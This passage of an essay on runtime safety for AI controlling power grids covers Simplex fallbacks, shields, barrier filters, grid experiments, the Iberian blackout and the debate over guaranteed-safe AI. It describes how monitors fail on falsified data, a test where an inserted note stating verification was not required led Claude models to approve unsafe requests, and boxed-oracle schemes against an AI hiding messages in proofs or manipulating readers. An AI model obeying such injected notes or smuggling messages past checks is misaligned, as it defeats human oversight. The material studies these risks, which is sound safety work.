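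Operators of a physical system often can't tell whether a command is the right one. Simplex checks only whether the fallback could still recover after the advanced controller's command, and allows the command if it could. Sha pointed to the Boeing 777, which has a complex main flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. An AI would have to operate under the same restriction, so the quality of the fallback limits how much an operator can gain from a better AI.

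### Why the AI must stop at 92 MW

Suppose the AI at the battery site and other demand can together raise the flow on the 100 MW line by at most 4 MW a minute, with other demand adding up to half a megawatt of that. A monitor reads the flow once a minute. The fallback controller is a small program that limits charging to 20 MW, which is safe because other demand never exceeds 80 MW. It needs a minute to take over, during which the flow may rise by another 4 MW.

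If the monitor reads a flow of *F* and lets the AI continue, the next reading may be *F* + 4. If the monitor calls the fallback at that point, the flow may reach *F* + 8 before charging drops. The AI may therefore continue only if

*F* + 4 + 4 ≤ 100, or *F* ≤ 92.

At a reading of 93 MW, the monitor must call the fallback at once, and the flow then peaks at 97 MW at most. A flow of 96 MW is still recoverable, because the fallback can keep the line within its limit, but it is too late to give the AI another minute of control. With 62 MW of other demand, the AI can charge at up to 30 MW under this rule, up from 20 MW when the gatekeeper needed a proof for the whole night.

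If the flow can rise by *r* MW a minute, the monitor takes a reading every *c* minutes and the takeover lasts *k* minutes, the threshold is 100 − *r*(*c* + *k*) MW. If both delays were one second, the AI could stay in control up to almost 99.9 MW. Engineers can free up capacity by making the monitor and the fallback faster, without changing the AI. They also don't have to trust the AI to keep to its share of the 4 MW, because the action interface can block any faster increase. The calculation assumes that nothing else on the line adds more than half a megawatt a minute. For systems with several controllers, *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) adds explicit guarantees between them.

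The recoverable states are easy to find for one line but hard to find for most machines. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain that overestimating the set of recoverable states is unsafe, while underestimating it makes the fallback take over too early. They calculated the sets in advance for a small wheeled robot in different conditions. As the robot drove, its decision module looked up the right set and could also choose among several fallback controllers. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and each decision took at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

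### Keeping a way out in storage

The original Simplex needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe in advance, and for many systems there is no direct method of building one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, do without that proof. In their version, neither controller has to be trustworthy:

1. The AI proposes a command.
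2. A second controller proposes a complete way out, which is a list of commands that begins with the AI's and ends with one that the system can repeat for ever.
3. The decision module uses a model of the system to work out every state that the list could lead to.
4. If all of them are safe, the module stores the list and carries out its first command.
5. If any is unsafe, or the check runs out of time, the module discards the new list and carries out the next command on the one it already holds.

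The safety proof assumes that the system starts with a safe list of commands in storage. When a command from a safe list is carried out, the rest of the list is still safe, and the module only ever replaces a safe list with another safe one. The module therefore always holds a safe list, whatever the two controllers do. A module that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this proof, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the AI keeps full control provided that its commands always leave a way out, that the second controller always finds it, and that the module always recognises it.

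At the battery site, such a list might be "raise the flow by 4 MW, then cut charging to 20 MW and stay there". If the fallback's one-minute delay comes from starting up and working out its commands, storing the list at the batteries removes the delay. The AI could then continue up to 96 MW.

In one simulation, neural networks steered fifteen F-16s across a circle, and two collided. With the stored lists and checks in place, all fifteen stayed 1,500 feet apart by flying in a pattern like a roundabout. The checks run during flight, so the method depends on a good model and a fast computer.

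### Shields and barrier functions

A shield leaves the AI in charge but replaces individual unsafe actions with safe ones. It uses a model to predict the result of each action. A well-designed shield also rejects an action that is safe now but leads to a state where every later choice is unsafe. Shields suit systems with a limited number of distinct choices, such as which power lines to switch on or off.

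For quantities that change gradually, engineers can use a control barrier function. This is the same idea as the barrier certificate for the line's temperature, but here it corrects commands while the system runs. Let *h* be the spare capacity on the line, so that *h* = 100 − flow. The filter allows a command only if

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *g*) *h*(now),

where *g* is the largest share of the spare capacity that one step may use up. With *g* = 0.25 and a flow of 80 MW, *h* is 20. After the next step it must be at least 15, so the flow may rise by at most 5 MW. At 92 MW the next step may add only 2 MW, and at 96 MW only 1 MW. After *n* steps, at least 0.75ⁿ of the original spare capacity is left. That fraction becomes very small but never reaches zero, so the flow never reaches 100 MW.

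If each step lasts a minute, the filter makes no difference below 84 MW, because the AI cannot raise the flow by more than 4 MW per step. Above that, the filter increasingly limits how fast the AI can raise the flow, whereas Simplex would let the AI raise it at full speed up to 92 MW and then take over completely. Above 98 MW, the filter allows a smaller rise than other demand alone might cause, so it has to reduce charging. It can always do this, because other demand accounts for at most 80 MW of the flow and the batteries draw the rest.

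| Method | What engineers need | When it intervenes | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A verified fallback and the set of states it can rescue | When waiting for the next reading could be too late | Gives control to the fallback |
| Black-box Simplex | A model fast enough to check a whole list of commands | When no new way out passes the check in time | Follows the stored list |
| Shield | A model of what each action does, and a safe substitute | When a proposed action is unsafe | Replaces that action |
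| Barrier filter | A function like *h*, and equations for how commands change it | When the margin would shrink too fast | Changes the command as little as possible |

Barrier filters are probably the least disruptive of the four, but Jäger and colleagues warn that near a limit they may switch on and off rapidly and wear out the equipment. If several limits conflict, there may also be no command that satisfies them all.

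### Tests on simulated grids

In the most thorough grid experiment, *Power System CBFs*, Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) put a barrier filter around the existing controllers of two standard test grids, with four and ten generators. Voltages had to stay within 5 per cent of their nominal values, and frequency within half a cycle per second of its own. When load on the smaller grid suddenly rose by 5 per cent, a voltage went out of range without the filter, but everything stayed within limits with it.

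When load on the larger grid rose by 15 per cent in one second, the worst monitored voltage fell to about 84 per cent of nominal without the filter and 92 per cent with it, based on the reported margins. Even the filtered voltage was below the 95 per cent limit. When load rose by 20 per cent, the unfiltered simulation ended in a voltage collapse after 2.6 seconds. The filtered grid survived the full 3.8 seconds, but again outside its limits. The filter could adjust the generators' settings only within a permitted range, and no adjustment in that range was enough to prevent the violations. In such cases it selects the smallest violation it can find, which is sensible but does not guarantee that the grid stays within its limits.

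Albustami and colleagues proved that limits would hold for a much gentler disturbance, a 2 per cent rise in load that stayed within 1 per cent of its forecast. The proof covered the voltages of the small grid for 1.5 seconds and the frequency of the larger one for 2.5 seconds. For a grid with 140 buses, the preparatory calculation did not finish in any practical time.

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield on Grid2Op, a simulator in which AI agents reroute power by switching lines. The limit was the thermal rating of each line. After a forced outage on a 14-bus grid, an AI without a shield averaged 50 of 200 steps and a peak loading of 121 per cent of a line's rating. With the shield it lasted 158 steps, but the peak was still 114 per cent. One likely reason for the remaining overload is that the shield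 replaced each rejected action with no action, which does not help when an outage has already overloaded a line. A shielded AI that chose from a short list of vetted actions lasted all 200 steps with a peak of 85 per cent, and its shield rarely intervened.

On a larger grid, the AI survived every run even without a shield, so we can learn little about shielding from that test. The results also warrant caution because each is an average of only 20 or 30 runs, and the paper still contains an instruction to insert its own figures.

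In another recent experiment, *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested a gate that simulates each command from a language model on a 14-bus grid before releasing it, and checks line flows, generator limits and how many customers would lose power. A random generator, set to propose unsafe commands 84 per cent of the time, stood in for a language model that an attacker had manipulated. In 500 trials, 421 unsafe commands went through without the gate and none with it. A filter that looked for suspicious wording let 210 through. The gate blocked no safe commands and usually took less than half a millisecond.

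Rafy used the same grid model to run the gate and to check its decisions, so the zero shows only that the software applies its own rule correctly. When the lines could carry 20 per cent less than in the gate's model, the gate approved 30 per cent of the unsafe commands. If the battery site's line could carry only 80 MW, the monitor would let the AI overload it by 12 MW before switching to the fallback.

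### Google's cooling system

Data centre cooling was an early use of these ideas. In 2016, Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended settings to the operators, and by 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the AI read thousands of sensors every five minutes, chose settings that it predicted would save energy, and discarded low-confidence options. The computer at the site checked the chosen settings against its own limits, and if the AI broke a limit, control passed smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also return to the ordinary rule-based controls at any time.

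The efficiency gain grew from 12 to about 30 per cent in nine months, although Google had deliberately kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the fallback took over, so its contribution is hard to tell. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not classify the system as reinforcement learning without a public primary source, but the safeguards would work the same way whatever method the AI used.

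In a later trial, described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues used AI to control cooling at a university campus and a large mixed-use building, saving about 9 and 13 per cent of the energy. They could guarantee limits on the AI's commands but not on later sensor readings, such as temperatures, because enforcing those limits depended on a prediction that the AI had learned. Small violations were acceptable, and the building's own control system could take over again.

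A fallback is easy to provide for cooling because the old controls were already installed and working, and buildings warm up slowly enough to leave time for a handover.

### When there is nothing safe to fall back on

Mehmood and colleagues give examples of how a system can end in a safe state: a car can pull over and stop, a drone can land, and a group of aircraft can circle until someone intervenes. A power grid has no equivalent, so if an AI balances the grid, its fallback must be able to balance it too.

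Conventional controls can take over a power grid from an AI today, but only in conditions they were designed for. An AI doing its job well could take the grid outside those conditions if it saved money by keeping fewer power plants in reserve than the controls need. To avoid this, the operator would have to give up some of the savings or build a better fallback. People could take over instead, but only while they keep their skills.

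The AI that plans repairs has no single fallback either. Stopping it partway through repairs might leave a line out of service and a transformer disassembled. A stored recovery plan would help. Before taking a line out of service, the AI would need a plan for restoring it, with crew and parts already booked, and a check that the grid could lose another line in the meantime.

For trees, the fallback could be a fixed trimming schedule, but it works only if the crews can still catch up. If they can trim 50 km of line a month and more than 300 km is due within the next six months, they will miss a deadline. The same test applies to any other period, at 50 km per month. A district can therefore reach an unrecoverable state months before a tree touches a line, and a monitor that only checks for branches near the wires would not detect it.

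### When the fallback is too slow

If the fallback at the battery site is an engineer who needs ten minutes to respond, the threshold becomes 100 − 4 × (1 + 10) = 56 MW. Other demand is never below 60 MW, so the AI could never operate. If the flow could rise by only 1 MW a minute, the threshold would be 89 MW, and the same engineer would be fast enough.

The software can be late too. In tests by Albustami and colleagues, the filter had 20 milliseconds for each step. During the most severe voltage test, it took 15 milliseconds on average but 87 at worst. The delays were longest when the grid was changing in the most complicated ways. Albustami and colleagues consider this acceptable for supervision but not for control with strict deadlines. Black-box Simplex handles late checks better because it can follow the stored list in the meantime.

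Engineers can also run a barrier filter without a central computer. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, split the filter among a grid's inverters, the devices that connect batteries and solar panels. Each inverter uses only its own estimates of the grid's frequency and how fast it is changing. This is quicker but only approximates the ideal filter, so the frequency may stray past its limits. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese calculate bounds on how far, allowing for delays, changes in load and errors in the frequency estimates.

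### When an attacker reaches the monitor

At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August 2017, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia. Engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*. Investigators then found Triton, a hacking tool designed to target the plant's safety controllers, which are meant to shut down equipment when everything else fails.

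*Triton (2017)*, from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), describes how the attackers gained remote access to a safety-system workstation and used it to reprogram the safety controllers. E&E News reports that they had also broken into the ordinary control system. They could therefore have caused a dangerous fault and disabled the protection against it, so the outcome depended on their restraint.

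Sha says engineers must verify, among other properties, that faults in the complex part of a Simplex system cannot corrupt the fallback or the software that switches to it. Triton is a reason to include the workstation that programs the fallback in that check. Sha also suggested building the fallback directly into a chip, which would protect it from faults in an operating system. At the battery site, engineers could allow changes to the fallback only in person.

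Even a monitor that hasn't been tampered with fails if its readings are false. If the flow is 97 MW and the meter shows 87 MW, the monitor lets the AI continue. Xia points out that Simplex and shields both depend on the monitor receiving accurate data about the state of the system. In Xia's test on the simulated 123-bus network, a gate given falsified data from solar installations approved 95 per cent of unsafe requests, even though it included standard tests for bad data. Querying the same compromised source again hardly helped.

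Another gate also used four independent customer meters and tried out part of each change before deciding whether to approve it. It approved only 3.1 per cent of unsafe requests, but rejected 22 per cent of safe ones, all of them close to the limit. Attacks designed against this gate got 20 per cent of unsafe requests through, so independent meters are a large improvement but not a guarantee. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly argues for giving a fallback different algorithms or sensors from the main controller, so that they share fewer faults.

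Xia also had three Claude models decide whether to approve requests, with access to the independent meters but without the gate. The models checked the meters in at least 89 per cent of cases without being told to, and none of the 174 unsafe requests with falsified data led to a violation. A simple script that trusted the falsified data carried out all 174. But when someone had inserted a note saying that verification was not required, the models approved three unsafe requests that the gate would have blocked.

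## Whether the model and the safety rule match the real system

Suppose a company opens an 8 MW data centre in the town, and nobody tells the engineers who maintain the gatekeeper's model. Other demand can now reach 88 MW, but the model still assumes a maximum of 80 MW. The AI asks to charge at 20 MW all night, and the verifier accepts the proof. On the next cold evening, the line carries 108 MW. The proof contains no mistake, but it relies on the old 80 MW maximum.

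The model gap is the difference between what a model allows and what can really happen. The specification gap is the difference between what the safety rule forbids and what people would consider harmful. For instance, a rule that keeps the load within 100 MW does not stop the AI from leaving the batteries empty the night before a storm. A verifier can't detect either gap, since both lie outside the proof.

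### Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann

Two critics have built their case against the guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed largely on these gaps. Andrew Dickson did so in an essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, did so in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal who now runs ARIA's programme, answered both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which quotes Dickson at length. His argument goes roughly like this:

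1. A proof is about a formal description, never about the world itself.
2. Any formal description of a physical system is simplified and uncertain.
3. Even a good description is useless without detailed data on the state of the system at the start.
4. So the most anyone can get is a guarantee about an approximation, over a short period.
5. The worst dangers from AI involve biology and people, which are harder still to describe, so guarantees will be missing where they matter most.

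Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance lander. Engineers proved that its onboard software was free of certain bugs, but nobody proved that Perseverance would land safely on Mars, or even that a transistor in its computer would not fail. Hatfield-Dodds adds that with a world model the problem has "just moved", because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather engineers spent the time listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

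Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect. She replies that a model can be accurate without being exact, as the range of 60 to 80 MW was before the data centre opened. This also answers the third premise, because only a model that predicts a single future needs complete data about the present.

This is logically correct, but allowing for more demand at the battery site leaves the AI less room to charge. If the engineers widen the range of demand to 88 MW, the AI may charge at only 12 MW. If they allow for 100 MW, it may not charge at all. A commenter on Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build models of this kind that are both sound and informative. The commenter is almost certainly Hatfield-Dodds, because another reader replies in agreement with "Zac". He is too pessimistic about a single power line, but he is right that a model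 should be tested for both properties, because a model that allows for every possibility is always sound but can't be used to approve any action.

One of Ammann's own examples shows how easily people can confuse a useful model with a sound one. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that modelled the bat's soft rubber as three extra springs. The model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann notes that nobody has certified how far the springs' behaviour can differ from that of real rubber.

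The sharpest disagreement is over DNA. Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark had suggested that machines which synthesise DNA should have to prove each sequence safe, and Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann thinks a cruder test would do, because a virus cannot infect people if none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, as over-approximations usually do. But it checks only for infection, so a sequence that codes for a toxin might pass, and a better model would still leave a specification gap. Omohundro answered the talk in another comment, saying that he and Tegmark had meant only that a machine should refuse any sequence missing from an approved list. That is much easier to build, but whoever draws up the list would have to work out which sequences are safe.

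Omohundro also argues more generally that engineers can design a system so that proofs about it are possible, as chip makers do with their design rules. In the town's case, they can change the electricity supply to fit the model. A circuit breaker that disconnects the town at 80 MW would make the gatekeeper's assumption true, but customers would lose power. A contract that requires the data centre to switch off first would be less disruptive.

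Ammann's reply about short horizons is stronger than it looks. Dickson treats a guarantee over a short period as a poor substitute for a real one. At the battery site, though, a short approval can do without the weakest assumption altogether. The gatekeeper's formula for short approvals still included the 80 MW ceiling, so with a meter reading of 84 MW it would approve 20 MW of charging, for a total of 104 MW. If the engineers delete the ceiling, the formula becomes

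*b* ≤ 100 − *d* − 0.5*t*,

and a reading of 84 MW permits 11 MW for ten minutes. The engineers no longer have to know what the town might do this winter, only how fast its demand can change in the next ten minutes. The data centre can still defeat them by switching on all 8 MW at once.

Her last reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where outsiders can audit them. That is a real advantage over a neural network, where an assumption about peak demand would be hard to find in the weights. But someone has to reread the list whenever a new customer connects, to check that the assumptions still hold.

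### Whether a guarantee makes monitoring pointless

Ammann also relies on a runtime monitor, which would switch to a fallback whenever the meter readings contradict the model. In a comment, Hatfield-Dodds calls this an excellent idea that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

The objection fails if taken literally, because the guarantee at the battery site is only that the line will not carry more than 100 MW if other demand stays within 80 MW. An engineer can be certain of that and still want a monitor to check whether demand is within 80 MW tonight, because the proof assumes that it is. The objection is stronger against the word "guarantee", which most people would take to mean an unconditional promise. Another commenter, who works on such systems and sees them as one imperfect layer of protection among several, thinks "guaranteed-safe" is a misnomer for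 that reason.

The objection is more damaging when the fallback depends on the same false assumption as the gatekeeper. At the battery site, the fallback only cuts charging to 20 MW. If demand reaches 88 MW, the monitor detects the error and triggers the fallback, but the line stays overloaded at 108 MW.

The fallback therefore has to be safe under weaker assumptions than the proof. If it cuts charging to zero, the line is safe at any demand up to 100 MW. It must also act in time. If the monitor reads demand once a minute and the takeover takes another minute, demand that rises by half a megawatt a minute can gain 1 MW before charging stops. When the AI is charging at 20 MW, the monitor should therefore raise the alarm if measured demand is above 79 MW. If the data centre switches on all at once while other demand is at its peak, the line may carry 108 MW for up to two minutes. A power line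 heats slowly enough that this may do no harm, if no relay trips first. A fallback would have far less time to respond to overvoltage on a large grid.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026. The panel's press briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), describes the event as the first European blackout caused by overvoltage. The blackout is a good test case for the gap between a model and the real system, because the physics was long established and the grid was the kind of well-understood domain that Ammann recommends.

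Voltage on a large grid depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing any work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce more of it than they absorb, so voltages tend to rise on sunny days, when local solar panels meet much of the demand.

According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, power swung back and forth across the grid twice shortly after noon. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but both steps raised the voltage. At 12:32 the main 400 kV network was still below 420 kV, within Spain's limit of 435 kV. Then large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, which also reduced the reactive power they absorbed. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of generation. With each loss, less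 reactive power was absorbed, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. By 12:33:18 more than 2.5 GW had been lost. A second later the peninsula began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and the last link to France opened at 12:33:24.

The table lists assumptions a planner might have built into a model of the Spanish grid, roughly in the order they failed.

| Assumption | What happened | Whether a planner could have known |
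|---|---|---|
| Conventional plants absorb reactive power as required | Several large ones reached the required value less than 75 per cent of the time | Yes, from measurements |
| Calming the swings leaves the voltage safe | The remedies pushed it up | Yes, from physics |
| Wind and solar plants absorb a steady amount | Absorption fell along with their output | Yes, Spanish rules had them run this way |
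| Operators can connect more shunt reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) in time | Only about 58 per cent of reactor capacity was connected, and the rest needed manual switching | Yes |
| Rooftop solar stays connected | Small systems switched off, unseen by grid operators | Only as a range |
| Plants stay connected up to the legal voltage | Some disconnected below it, or without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass | Only by checking each plant |
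| Disconnecting customers stops a collapse | The automatic scheme worked as designed and made no difference | Yes, its designers had planned for shortages |

Most of this was known before the blackout. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, reports that the Spanish operator had already recognised that wind and solar plants should help control voltage and was waiting for regulators to approve the change. It concludes that the conditions "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports that voltages in Spain had repeatedly exceeded their limits before, and that overvoltage had often disconnected both plants and customers. Two power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for that review and have an interest in blaming the grid's management more than its power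 plants, but the panel too found that voltage control was the central problem.

The trip settings are a harder case. Dickson asked how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposed authenticating the proof cryptographically and protecting the hardware from tampering. But even without tampering, plants in Spain had protection settings that differed from the rules, so a model based on the rules would have been unsound from the start.

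A more thorough modeller could not have found every cause either. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that it could not establish why some generators had tripped, because their owners had no recordings of the fault. Some events also happened in parts of the grid that the operators could not fully observe. Ammann's point about accuracy holds up well here, because a sound model only has to allow that any plant may disconnect once the voltage is high, without explaining why.

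Such a model can be built, at least in hindsight. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reproduces the mechanism on a simulated grid with 2,000 buses and detects the event that starts it. One lesson is that the relevant voltage may be the one the plant's relay measures, on the far side of a transformer from the main network. A model without the transformers could therefore show a healthy grid while the relays were about to trip.

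A gatekeeper with a sound model would probably have refused the operating plan for 28 April. If any plant may disconnect at high voltage, the grid needs either lower voltages or a large reserve of equipment that can absorb reactive power quickly. EPRI notes that fewer voltage-controlling generators were scheduled for that day than for any other day that year, and that nobody had replaced one that dropped out the night before. Running more of them would have cost money on every sunny day, to prevent something that had never happened in Europe. A gatekeeper also can't simply refuse the plan for a whole grid, because somebody has to run the grid in the meantime.

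The panel's remedies are largely of Omohundro's kind. It recommends that Spain keep its main network below 420 kV, switch its reactors automatically and check that the plants' protection settings are correct. These measures would make the grid behave more like a model that an engineer could write down. This evidence suggests that the gap between a power grid and its model depends more on what operators measure and regulators enforce than on unknown physics.

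Monitoring would have helped only if it had started long before the collapse. At 12:32:00, all voltages on the main network were within Spanish limits, and the separation from Europe began 79 seconds later. The automatic defences, like the battery site's fallback, were designed for a different emergency. EPRI adds that disconnecting customers can sometimes make overvoltage worse.

The blackout also exposed a specification gap. Europe's official scale for grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN*, a blog post that reproduces the relevant part of the panel's report, shows that the voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent too high for 16 seconds, so by that scale no voltage violation occurred before the blackout. The swings didn't count as violations either. The scale is meant for reporting incidents, not for running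 a grid, but an engineer looking for a ready-made safety rule might well have copied it.

### A line that is switched off but live

An obvious rule for protecting the repair planner's crews is "the line is switched off before work starts". The planner can prove that it complies by showing that the substation breaker opens at nine and the crew begins at ten. This was a good rule when all the power came from the substation, but some now comes from solar panels on customers' roofs, which can keep the line live after the breaker opens.

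Transformers work in both directions. One that reduces 11,000 volts to 230 for a row of houses will also turn 230 volts from a rooftop solar system back into 11,000 on the line, a hazard known as back-feed. Solar inverters are supposed to switch off when they lose the grid, and they nearly always do. But if the panels on the isolated stretch produce about as much power as its houses use, voltage and frequency hardly change, and the inverters may be slow to detect the outage. A badly connected home generator has no such protection. In either case, the crew could touch a live wire even though the planner has fully satisfied its rule.

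A power line can be live even when its breaker is open. Whether missing this is a model gap or a specification gap depends on how the engineers wrote the safety rule. The specification is wrong if the rule requires only an open breaker. If the rule is that nobody touches a live wire, the specification is right, and the error is in modeling every line with an open breaker as dead.

Ammann suggests using AI to look for such holes by generating surprising consequences of a rule. A search inside the formal model would not find this one, because the model omits solar panels and so contains no case in which they electrocute someone. A language model trained on accident reports might well suggest that case, and an engineer could then add the panels to the formal model. Dickson expected AI to help more with proofs than with modelling, and so far the help with proofs has come first.

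Line crews already follow a better rule. They test the wires where they will work, then connect them to earth until everyone has finished. Earthing holds the voltage down whatever the source, so nobody has to list every panel and generator in the district. Rules about the dangerous condition itself usually hold up better when the world changes than rules about one of its causes. But here the proof depends on a person with a voltage tester, who may be tired or in a hurry.

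### Deciding who loses power

Back-feed is at least a mistake that everyone would want to correct. Suppose instead that storm damage leaves the line able to carry only 70 MW on an evening when customers want 80. The AI stops charging, but somebody still has to go without 10 MW. Three districts each use that much:

- The harbour has 200 customers, including a nursing home where 40 residents depend on electrical medical equipment.
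- The old town has 6,000 homes and 30 such people, and has gone longest without a power cut.
- The new estate has 9,000 homes and 10 such people.

A rule to disconnect as few customers as possible would cut off the harbour. A rule that protects people on medical equipment would cut off the new estate, and one that shares out power cuts in turn would cut off the old town. All three rules are precise, and a verifier could check any of them in a moment. No measurement of the grid could show which rule is correct, because the choice is about which people should lose power.

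Ammann argues that written specifications help because the public can debate and audit them, and that society should ideally settle such criteria by collective deliberation. That is a good argument for writing the rule down, but doing so doesn't ensure that the right people write it. An engineer with a deadline may choose "fewest customers" as the criterion simply because the utility already has customer numbers in its database.

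Leaving the choice out of the rule doesn't solve the problem either, because every gap in a specification gives the AI some discretion. Suppose the rule requires the AI only to shed 10 MW and spare the hospital. Cutting power to any of the three districts would satisfy it, so the AI would decide which one loses power, for reasons that nobody has checked.

Even the engineering part of the rule can go wrong. Power Magazine reports that emergency schemes often cut off solar generation along with the customers. A street that uses 5 MW at noon and produces 7 MW on its roofs is sending 2 MW to the rest of the grid. Disconnecting it to save 5 MW would make the shortage 2 MW worse.

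### Where people enter the model

Large numbers of people can be easy to predict. Suppose 10,000 households each have a 7 kW car charger and a 10 per cent chance of using it at any given moment. If they act independently, the chargers draw 7 MW on average and hardly ever more than 8 MW. But if a cheap tariff starts at midnight and half the households set their timers for it, they are no longer acting independently, and the load jumps to 35 MW at once.

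Something similar happens in electricity markets when each company reacts sensibly to its own schedule. EPRI notes that market schedule changes at the top of the hour have contributed to power swings in Spain before, and Power Magazine lists the fast changes in output that follow these schedule changes among the factors behind the blackout.

People also adapt to the system the model describes. If the battery AI always gives way when the line is nearly full, a developer may notice that the town has never come close to a power cut and decide there is room for a data centre. The assumption about peak demand would then be false, partly because the gatekeeper had worked so well.

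Ammann is about right on where the approach can be used. Her criteria resemble Dalrymple's for a first application, but she adds that the approach is less suitable where the result depends on what individual people do and their differences don't average out. She rules out using it to make chatbots safe, because language is too open for anyone to specify what would be safe. She also excludes any AI that can discover and exploit new physical principles, because a model built from known physics wouldn't protect against it.

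Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates argue the approach is feasible by talking about closed, well-understood domains, but argue it is important by talking about the need to secure powerful AI in general. The complaint is fair, but it applies less to infrastructure, where doing the narrow job is valuable in itself. He also called the whole proposal "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration. ARIA has since dropped the second phase of the projects most likely to produce one on a power grid.

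By this standard, charging batteries and dispatching generators are still suitable jobs for an AI, provided that the engineers allow for customers who act in unison. Bargaining with those customers and talking an operator through an emergency are not. Only part of the repair planner's job is suitable. A gatekeeper could check whether the grid can do without a line during a repair, but not how a crew will interpret the planner's instructions or whether the planner worded them to mislead the crew.

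One reader asked Ammann how anybody could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that a person can safely receive a limited number of bits from the AI and ensuring that the AI never sends more, but admitted that nobody yet knows what the number should be.

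## Accepting only answers that are provably unique

A few researchers have tried to cut the number of bits a person receives from a very capable AI to zero, rather than look for a safe number. Isolation alone can't do this. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that an AI behind perfect barriers still affects the world through its answers, and could use them to manipulate or bribe whoever reads them. One of the paper's remedies is to let the AI choose only from a limited set of answers that people know or strongly suspect to be safe, but that requires people to have the answers already. A stricter scheme works for problems that nobody has solved, by accepting only a provably unique answer.

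### One permitted answer

David Dalrymple described the scheme in a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. He considers isolating the AI the easy part, and the hard part getting useful work out of it:

1. People write a problem in the language of the world model, with enough criteria that only one answer can be best.
2. The isolated AI returns an answer, with a proof that it meets the criteria and that no other answer does.
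3. A verifier checks the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the answer leaves the box. If not, nothing does.

The proof itself should stay in the box, because the AI could word a valid proof in many ways and hide a message in the wording. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, an online essay, describes a similar design in which the checker discards the proof.

The argument for safety is short:

1. The problem determines the answer before the AI starts work.
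2. The verifier releases that answer or nothing.
3. The AI therefore can't choose what the answer contains, only whether it comes out.
4. Nobody can put a message into something whose contents they can't choose.
5. So the AI can't use the answer to threaten, persuade or mislead anyone, however capable it is and whatever it wants.

If someone asks for the prime factors of 8,051, smallest first, the only correct reply is "83, 97". If the request doesn't specify an order, the AI can also reply "97, 83", and its choice can carry one bit. Cryptographers worry about the same thing in encryption software that a spy agency has secretly replaced. Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014) call it the "danger of choice", and blame the trend towards protocols with many open-ended options.

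An early version of the scheme let the AI influence which solution its owner received by hiding others. Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) imagined a hostile genie in a bottle with a filter that reports only whether the genie has found a solution. The owner can extract a full solution by asking whether there is one of length 1, then 2, and so on, and then whether there is one that begins with 0, continuing digit by digit. But the genie doesn't have to prove a "no". Suppose the solutions are 011, 101 and 110. If the genie hides 011, the owner gets 101, and if it also hides 101, the owner gets 110. Christiano had hoped that the threat of destruction would keep genies honest, but after readers objected he added that the scheme "doesn't work at all". Requiring a proof of uniqueness fixes this part of the scheme, because the AI must then also prove that 011 is not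 a solution before anyone will accept 101.

*Gatekeeper variation*, a proposal credited to Zvi Schreiber, requires the people asking to prove that a problem has at most one valid answer before the AI sees it. This is easy for prime factorization, since every whole number has only one set of prime factors, but few engineering problems have a similar uniqueness theorem.

### Counting the AI's choices

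If *N* answers are acceptable, the AI's choice among them can carry log₂ *N* bits, so 1,024 acceptable designs allow 10 bits. If only one answer is acceptable, the AI can send just one bit, by either answering or refusing.

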